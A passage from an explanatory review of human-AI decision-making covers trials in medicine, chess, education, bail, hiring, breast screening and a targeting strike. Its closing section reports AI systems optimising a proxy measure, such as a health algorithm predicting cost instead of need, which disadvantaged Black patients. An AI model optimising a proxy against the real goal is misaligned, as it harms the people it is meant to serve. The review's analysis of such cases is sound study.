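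Participants wrote five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, and people with AI about 37%. A random choice would succeed 20% of the time. People with AI still chose better ideas, because all five of theirs tended to be better. The researchers conclude that human judgement remains valuable for selecting ideas. Their data support only a weaker claim, that people chose somewhat less well after using AI. They did not test whether an AI would have chosen better.

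People with AI were also less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, even though their proposals were better on average. The physicians using RaDaR erred in the opposite direction, so AI does not affect confidence the same way in every task. The AI-assisted proposals were also more alike, which could matter to a company that wants a wide range of ideas.

### Private knowledge and the design of the work

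These six trials differ in whether people knew anything the model couldn't know, and in who decided how they would use it:

| Trial | Knowledge only people had | Use of the AI | AI alone scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | none about the case | free chat | yes | no clear gain |
| Patient management | none about the case | free chat | yes | augmentation |
| Rare diseases | none about the case | purpose-built tool | no | augmentation |
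| Inventory | none about the product | fixed sequence | yes | complementarity |
| Checking research | none about the paper | free chat | no | no gain |
| New products | years in the business | free chat, suggested prompts | no | augmentation |

As in the emergency-department test of o1, the physicians in the medical trials worked from written cases, so they had no chance to notice a decisive fact that the model lacked. Procter & Gamble's staff did bring knowledge that the model lacked, but without a score for the AI alone we can't tell how much that knowledge added. A trial with real patients that scored physicians alone, the AI alone and physicians using the AI would be much more informative.

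The inventory game was the only trial with a fixed sequence of steps and the only one to show complementarity. This is just one experiment, but the score fell when the person could only give guidance, which supports the idea that design matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) also supports it. In this radiology experiment, the format of the model's advice strongly affected how much it helped physicians. The model's standard answers and its lists of possible diagnoses brought no significant gain.

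There is less evidence that training people to write better prompts helps. At Procter & Gamble, only 38% of the participants with AI used the prompts they were given, and those who did performed no better than the rest. Researchers in the replication games had an hour's training with ChatGPT, but those who used it still found fewer major errors than those who didn't.

### What changes with newer models

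Both of Goh and colleagues' trials used GPT-4 as it was in 2023 and early 2024, and AI alone has improved a great deal since. In *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Revell (October 2026) reported that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Such comparisons often don't test physicians working with AI. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested physicians and several recent models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, on simulated consultations, but never had them work together. The kidney trial with GPT-5 scored professionals alone, GPT-5 alone and the two together, and GPT-5 alone did best.

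*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a trial from August 2026 in which 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time without a model and 82.6% with one. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted its advice 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Both rates shifted considerably when the model supplied a supporting citation.

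These two rates show what it would take for such physicians to beat their model. Assuming they never change an answer on which they and the model agree, they must rightly overrule it more often than they wrongly do. They rejected 35.7% of its good advice, so the condition is

0.646 · D > 0.357 · M,

where D is the number of cases that only the physician got right and M is the number that only the model got right. D has to be more than about 55 for every 100 in M.

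If a new model left only 20 cases that physicians alone got right (D) for every 100 that the model alone got right (M), physicians with the same habits would lose about 36 right answers by rejecting good advice and gain about 13 by resisting bad advice. The model would then do better on its own. To stay ahead while still resisting 64.6% of the bad advice, physicians would have to reject good advice in no more than about 13% of the cases in M, compared with 35.7% now.

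## Experiments on how AI advice changes a person's judgement

A person can improve on an AI's answers only if she notices some of its mistakes, and for that she needs her own judgement. AI advice can change how hard people think, how confident they feel and whether they admit that they don't know. The calculation about physicians overruling their model left out these changes because it treated the physicians' habits as fixed. Experiments can measure the changes by comparing people who get advice with people who don't, or by recording the same person's answer before and after the advice.

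### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some people could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers deliberately chose details that the model almost always got wrong.

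In the first four experiments people chose whether to ask for advice, and in the last it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the table, the figures before each slash are for people without AI and those after it are for people with AI:

| Experiment | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
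|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% / 6% | not reported |
| 1b | 44% / 3% | not reported |
| 2, unpaid | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. The AI was assigned at random, so some people who had it must have missed questions they would have got right without it. People with AI were also much more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence among unpaid participants was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

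Paid participants asked for advice less often than unpaid ones and got more answers right when they had the AI, but they still declined to answer far too rarely. Under this payment scheme, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI in experiment 3 got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which works out at an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

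Giving people advice that is nearly always wrong lets an experiment rule out the possibility that they stopped saying "I don't know" because they had learned the right answer from the AI. But such advice can't show that deferring to AI is a bad habit in general. Someone who gets 28% of these questions right alone would do better, on average, by following any AI that gets more than 28% right. Several leading models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were often right on five of the six questions. Participants who had found chatbots reliable before had some reason to trust this one.

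The experiments are strong evidence that people often can't tell when a fluent answer is wrong, and that they don't treat their own ignorance as a reason for caution. The experiments don't show how much harm this does in everyday use, or what would happen with an AI that declined to answer when it didn't know.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations are supposed to let people check an AI's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, tested whether they do, using CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and displays passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer.

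CORA made them more accurate overall, but how they handled disagreements depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept her answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

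Chanda and colleagues think that physicians often failed to notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to answer the question. Trusting answers that seemed well supported still helped the physicians overall, because they gained 93 right answers and lost 15.

The fall in resistance from 92% to 34.8% is large, but it comes from only 48 decisions. The physicians' own ratings of the citations also determined how each case was classified. A plausible wrong answer might lead a physician both to rate its citations generously and to abandon her own answer, even if the citations had no effect on her. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the citations at random to find out whether it affects physicians' decisions.

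The counts also imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the trial shows augmentation but not complementarity. For every 100 cases that only CORA got right, there were 28 that only the physician got right. Physicians with these habits would need about twice that many to beat CORA alone.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which some of 111 medical students received AI explanations. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy.

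### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every assessment against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

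The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and it slowed them down by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions had no benefit on average, but they helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain.

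To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* · log(own odds).

A rational person would have *b* = *d* = 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. The estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, close to Kong and colleagues' estimate for online workers. The best-fitting model also assumed that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, which is the mistake in Kong and colleagues' model of correlation neglect.

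A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Giving the prediction too little weight can't explain the harm, because moving only part of the way in the right direction is still a gain. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI puts one patient's risk at 30%. On its own, that is a reason for concern. But a radiologist who has noticed a worrying shadow on the same X-ray might expect the AI to give a much higher figure if the shadow were a sign of disease. The 30% should then reassure her, but if she treats it as an independent second opinion, she will become more worried. The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas a rational person with the same information would have lowered them.

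Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. For one common finding, radiologists would handle about half the cases even if missing the condition were extremely harmful, and they would read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The experiment did not test whether training could correct the mistakes. Another remedy is to change the AI. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI trained on different information might help a team more, because less of its information would overlap with the person's and be counted twice.

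*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports that, without AI, clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most informative. The pattern reversed when they also saw the AI's predictions. If that holds more widely, AI advice could make people worse at spotting broken-leg cases. However, Agarwal and colleagues found no clear sign that AI reduced the *average* benefit of clinical history.

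The radiologists were much more cautious than the people answering film questions. One likely reason is that radiologists have expert opinions to hold on to, while hardly anyone has a firm opinion about the film questions. But people can also be stubborn without being experts. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers of varying quality. The paper reports that participants gave too much weight to their own judgement, even when they knew how good each adviser was, and that they fell particularly far short of the best possible use of advice when the adviser was very good.

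In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and they were drawn to it whether or not it improved their answer. This effect appeared stronger under time pressure. So a general warning to trust AI less would help some people and harm others. People mostly lack a way to tell good advice from bad.

### Making people think first

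One possible remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the cases.

In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In three other designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice or click a button to see it. These three worked about equally well, so the table combines them:

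| | No AI | Advice at once | Think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first made people much better at resisting wrong advice, though still worse than people who never saw the advice. Overall accuracy barely changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, so participants who thought first seem to have rejected some good advice too. At those rates, thinking first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about one case in five. This rough estimate suggests that the more accurate the AI is, the harder it will be to justify these designs by average accuracy. They could still be worthwhile if the errors people catch are especially serious.

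The designs have other drawbacks. A 30-second wait would add about 18% to the 2.8 minutes that radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study spent on each patient. Participants rated the think-first designs as more complex, and the more they trusted and liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chose software by staff preference could therefore end up with the less safe design. The benefit was clearest for people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, they got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time if they thought first, compared with 2% otherwise. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance.

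People can give up a right answer even when they answer before seeing the AI's advice. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial always answered first, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. They also had to judge the citations before making a final decision, which can prompt reflection. This step may have helped when it exposed a lack of evidence, since physicians then kept 23 of 25 right answers. But every physician did both, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of either step.

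### Naming the move or flagging the position

An AI can also show people where to concentrate without giving them an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this kind of help with direct advice in full games of chess. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, and 36 of the players held master titles. At certain critical moments, the AI either named the best move (an action signal) or indicated only that the position deserved close attention (an attention signal). In other games, players had no help.

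Action signals improved the immediate move most, and players made that move quickly. But they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following moves, when they had no help. Attention signals improved the immediate move less and slowed players down, but they also improved later moves. Both kinds of signal were better than no help. For expert players, attention signals provided over 70% of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players gained less from attention signals, presumably because they were less able to find a good move even when they knew there was one.

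Poulidis and colleagues think that being told the move interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. The move itself may also have been part of the problem. A chess engine's best move assumes that the player will continue perfectly, which most people can't do. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, therefore propose recommending the move *a* that maximises

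Q_H(s, a) instead of Q*(s, a).

Here *s* is the position, Q* is the expected result if every later move is perfect, and Q_H is the expected result given how people actually play. For example, a sacrifice might win with perfect play, but the player has only a 40% chance of following it up correctly. A quieter move gives her a 70% chance of winning. An ordinary engine recommends the sacrifice, but the quieter move is better for her.

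If difficult positions caused the later mistakes, an AI could prevent many of those mistakes by recommending moves that suit the player. If players made the mistakes because they put in less effort, better recommendations wouldn't help, and attention signals would be safer.

Attention signals may also work less well outside chess. The AI in this experiment was very good at judging positions, but a hospital system might fail to flag a dangerous case, and doctors who had come to expect a warning might then look less carefully. People also need time to think after an attention signal, which a pilot about to collide with another aircraft doesn't have.

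### Better with AI, worse without it

The chess players' later mistakes happened within a single game, but AI can also affect what people learn. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI, but once it was taken away they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu attributes this to AI leading people to expect immediate answers, which denies them the experience of working through difficulties.

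*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a school trial by Bastani and colleagues that found the same reversal. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. At that rate, a student who would otherwise have scored 60 would score about 50.

The exam is the better measure for students, because they practise in order to learn. An employee who always has AI available may reasonably care more about her results with it. But she also needs enough skill to catch its mistakes, and a decline in that skill may barely show in those results. Suppose Chanda and colleagues' physicians became unable to solve a quarter of the 48 cases that they, but not the AI, had got right. They had kept their right answers in about two-thirds of those cases, so they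 would lose about eight right answers out of 736. Their accuracy with AI would fall by only about one percentage point, although they would have lost a quarter of the cases in which they could correct the AI.

Neither Liu's trials nor the school trial followed experienced professionals at work, though researchers have reported a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI. In the Wharton discussion, Prasanna Tambe suggested that employers periodically remove access to AI to maintain people's skills. That would also let employers measure unaided performance. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure it after people had used their think-first designs. Attention signals improved both the assisted decision and later unaided ones, but only over the rest of a chess game.

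## Decision aids observed in working institutions

Mistakes in an experiment rarely hurt anyone, and most participants use the AI for no more than a few hours. Judges and radiologists may use one system for years on cases that matter, which gives them more reason to be careful and more time to learn its weaknesses. But they may also be busier than volunteers, and they often don't find out whether they were right. Records from courts, companies and hospitals show how people use decision aids under these conditions.

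### Judges who override risk scores

The New York bail study compared an algorithm's choices with judges' past decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in another large American city who receive an algorithm's recommendation and can override it.

For each defendant, the judge gets a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again before the case ends. The algorithm recommends jail for anyone with a 6 on the arrest score, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to jail.

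A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged the risk. She may also accept its risk scores but think the city should jail fewer people, which is a value judgement. To test only her predictions, Angelova and colleagues compare her with the algorithm at her own release rate:

ΔM = M_J − M_A.

M_J is the share of the defendants the judge released who then missed a court date or were arrested again. M_A is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. If the difference, ΔM = M_J − M_A, is above zero, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

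M_A is hard to estimate because of the selective-labels problem, since the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. But as in New York, judges were assigned cases more or less at random, and some released nearly everyone below a given score, so the behaviour of almost that whole group was observed. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone in the group.

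About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by picking at random whom to jail, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed a court date or were arrested again. An estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have missed court or been rearrested if released. The 9% is very uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. But the estimates give no sign that judges were jailing the riskiest people.

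The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so a person with an algorithm can beat the algorithm alone. Establishing complementarity would also require knowing how well these judges did without the algorithm's scores, which we can't observe because every judge saw them. The estimates are too noisy to reliably identify which judges beat the algorithm, but the differences between judges are not just luck. For each additional point of ΔM predicted from the first half of a judge's cases, ΔM in the second half was about 0.7 points higher on average.

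Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm with all the others, to find out what distinguished the better judges. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. Experience, gender, political affiliation and legal training made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among several characteristics, so it could be due to chance.

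The groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignores. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to override the algorithm and jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant whom police had arrested for a serious violent crime while he awaited trial. That arrest was not evidence about the defendants they went on to jail.

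*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, treats the evidence about the better judges as only suggestive, because the sample of 62 judges is small. The judges usually decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the study can't show whether meeting a defendant improves a judge's predictions.

By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, but judges who pass sentence must consider other factors too. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but judges regularly departed from its recommendations. A young offender who is likely to reoffend may not deserve a longer sentence, so these departures were not necessarily mistakes, even when the tool's predictions were correct.

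The freedom to depart from a decision aid's advice also lets judges treat people unequally. Virginia's judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities in pretrial release increased.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than the information in it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that this happens because a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. For example, people may blame a judge less for releasing a defendant who then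 commits a crime if the algorithm had recommended release.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers could still overrule the test's recommendations, and the more often they did so, the sooner their hires tended to leave, even among managers with similar applicants to choose from.

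Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. If managers had mostly overruled it because they noticed something useful in an interview, their hires should have stayed longer, but they did not. This fits the earlier research comparing practitioners with formulas, in which interviews did not help practitioners match the formulas.

The result is an average, so some exceptions may have been good. The firms did not randomly assign managers to overrule the test, and a manager might make more exceptions at a branch where workers tend to leave quickly anyway. How long a worker stays is only one measure of a good hire.

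The bail judges who did better overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest. So an employer or a court can't assume that the people who override a system most often use it worst, and has to compare the results of their overrides.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

It is usually hard to tell whether people notice an algorithm's mistakes, because nobody knows at the time which scores are wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a natural test. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some of its data on families' earlier contact with child-welfare services, so it showed staff some wrong scores.

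*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores that the system should have shown. Staff missed some errors, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes this partly to staff being free to look up the correct information. Suppose a family has had three earlier investigations but the system counts none. The score will be too low, but a worker who opens the family's file can see all three. Staff who saw only the score would have no way to notice the error.

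This is good evidence that people can catch errors in real cases, but it doesn't establish human correction in the strict sense, which requires people to be right in most of their disagreements with the AI. A corrected score is still an estimate of the risk to a child. Wrong inputs are also among the easier errors to catch. If an algorithm gives the wrong weight to correct facts, people can't find the error by checking the file.

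### Breast screening with one reader or two

In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether an AI could reduce this work safely by choosing which mammograms needed a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

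1. The AI gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads it if the score is 9 or lower, and two read it if the score is 10.
3. Radiologists see the score from the start. If it is 8 or higher, they can also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas, but only after examining the image without them.
4. Radiologists decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. The trial instructed them to call back the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

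The researchers wanted the score to make the radiologists more suspicious of images where cancer was likely and less suspicious of those where it was unlikely. Showing the marks later resembles the think-first designs.

MASAI assigned women to the two groups at random, which makes it much stronger evidence than most records from daily practice. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gave the final results in January 2026 and added the interval cancers, which screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

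| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman with almost the same number of false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Most of that reduction came from having one radiologist instead of two read about 92% of the mammograms.

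The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8% without it. It found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If the two groups had about the same number of cancers at the start, most of the other 65 would, without AI, have been found at a later screening or never. The higher detection rate alone doesn't show how much women benefited, because finding a dangerous cancer early helps, but some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, and treating those would not help.

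Chance may explain part of the difference. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the least likely to be dangerous. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless cancers.

MASAI can't test complementarity, because the AI never read mammograms alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test an AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04), while one radiologist with the AI found 1.04 times as many as two radiologists (1.00 to 1.09). The intervals overlap and the ratios don't include false alarms, so they don't settle whether adding a radiologist improved on the AI alone.

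MASAI provides some evidence of what radiologists contribute. The AI placed 655 women in its highest-risk group, and radiologists called back only 38.9% of them, despite their instructions. If they had called back everyone in that group, about 400 more women would have had further tests, and total recalls would have risen by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues conclude that leaving this decision to radiologists kept false alarms low. That is probably right, but the recall figures don't show how many of the women not called back had cancer.

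### Endoscopists without their AI

During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). In one randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. However, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday use have cast doubt on the benefit.

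A Polish study examined how endoscopists performed without AI after they had begun using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. If AI caused the drop, patients could be worse off whenever the system is unavailable, and doctors might also be worse at finding growths that the AI misses.

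But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics may have been busier. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists also did only some of their examinations without it. If they tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the unaided examinations would fall even if nobody had lost any skill. A comparison with similar clinics that had not introduced AI would help rule out some of these explanations.

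The review therefore treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right. The result is consistent with the randomised classroom and laboratory trials in which people did worse after losing access to AI, but on its own it is weak evidence that experienced doctors lose skill.

Some evidence also points in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. They looked back at the records of only six endoscopists, so individual talent could easily explain the difference. AI could also help beginners learn what to look for and still make experienced doctors less attentive.

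### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform that runs on Palantir software. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

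Press reports citing US officials attribute the Minab school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *Explained| How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not been properly updated. Erfan, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, also lists staff cuts as a cause, although the headline mentions only AI.

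Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't yet check these accounts.

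If the press reports are correct, the case shows that having a person make the final decision, as many rules on human oversight require, doesn't always prevent a disastrous error. A single case can't show how often such errors happen or whether AI made this one more likely. An analyst working without AI from the same outdated record might have chosen the same building, but an analyst with several hours to spend on it might have looked for newer images and seen a school. To tell which is more likely, investigators would need to know who approved the target, what information they had and how long they spent on it.

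The pace of the attack suggests that people may have had too little time to check targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though each check could have taken longer because many people work at once and may have prepared targets in advance. But O'Connor reports that former officials think the AI systems largely worked as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

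More time would have helped only if the people checking the target had better information. In Allegheny County, the correct facts were in the files, so staff could compare them with the score. In Minab, according to press reports, the record was out of date, so anyone who checked the target against it would have found that the two agreed.

### Missing outcomes, selected users and changing systems

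Missing outcomes affect hiring as well as bail, because an employer never finds out how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Angelova and colleagues calculated that the share of bail judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved. Using the random assignment of cases and cautious assumptions about the remaining defendants, they narrowed the range to at least 87%. Missing outcomes were less of a problem in MASAI, because the researchers followed the women whom screening had cleared.

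The people who use a new system may also differ from those who don't. If a hospital's most careful radiologists are the first to try an AI, their results may be better because of their care and not the AI. MASAI's radiologists avoided this by rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. But all 16 worked at one centre, and 14 had more than five years of experience, so a hospital with newer staff might get different results.

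People also change as they use a system. In MASAI's first 80,000 women, radiologists with AI found 244 cancers and those without it found 203. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 cancers among the remaining 26,000 or so women, a much larger relative difference. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better and come to trust it more. The later group had few cancers, so the larger difference could also be due to chance.

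MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was about 45% with both versions. A hospital that installs the newer version would therefore send more of the detectable cancers to two readers, but it can't assume that it would miss fewer interval cancers.

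A system may also perform differently in a new place even if nobody changes the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 past mammograms from England's health service. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, the data differed enough that they had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a mammogram.

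In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI in breast screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial is much larger than MASAI, so it should measure the effects on cancer detection more precisely. However, hospitals may be using newer versions of the AI by the time the results are published.

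## Observed cases of AI optimising the wrong measure

A breast-screening trial can check an AI's results against cancers that doctors later confirm. Many other systems optimise a proxy for the real goal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and Goodhart's law describe how optimising a proxy hard can do harm. Real systems have gone wrong in related ways, though few of these cases match the theory closely.

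### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems use an algorithm to decide which patients with complex needs get extra help. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, and *Digital health promotion* points out that financial data are easier to obtain.

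But costs also depend on whether patients get care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains that Black patients typically have lower costs because they are less likely to seek or receive care. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 worth of care next year, but one gets all of it while the other struggles to get appointments and receives only $6,000. An algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would rank the first patient above the second although they are equally ill, so a more powerful model would not have fixed the problem.

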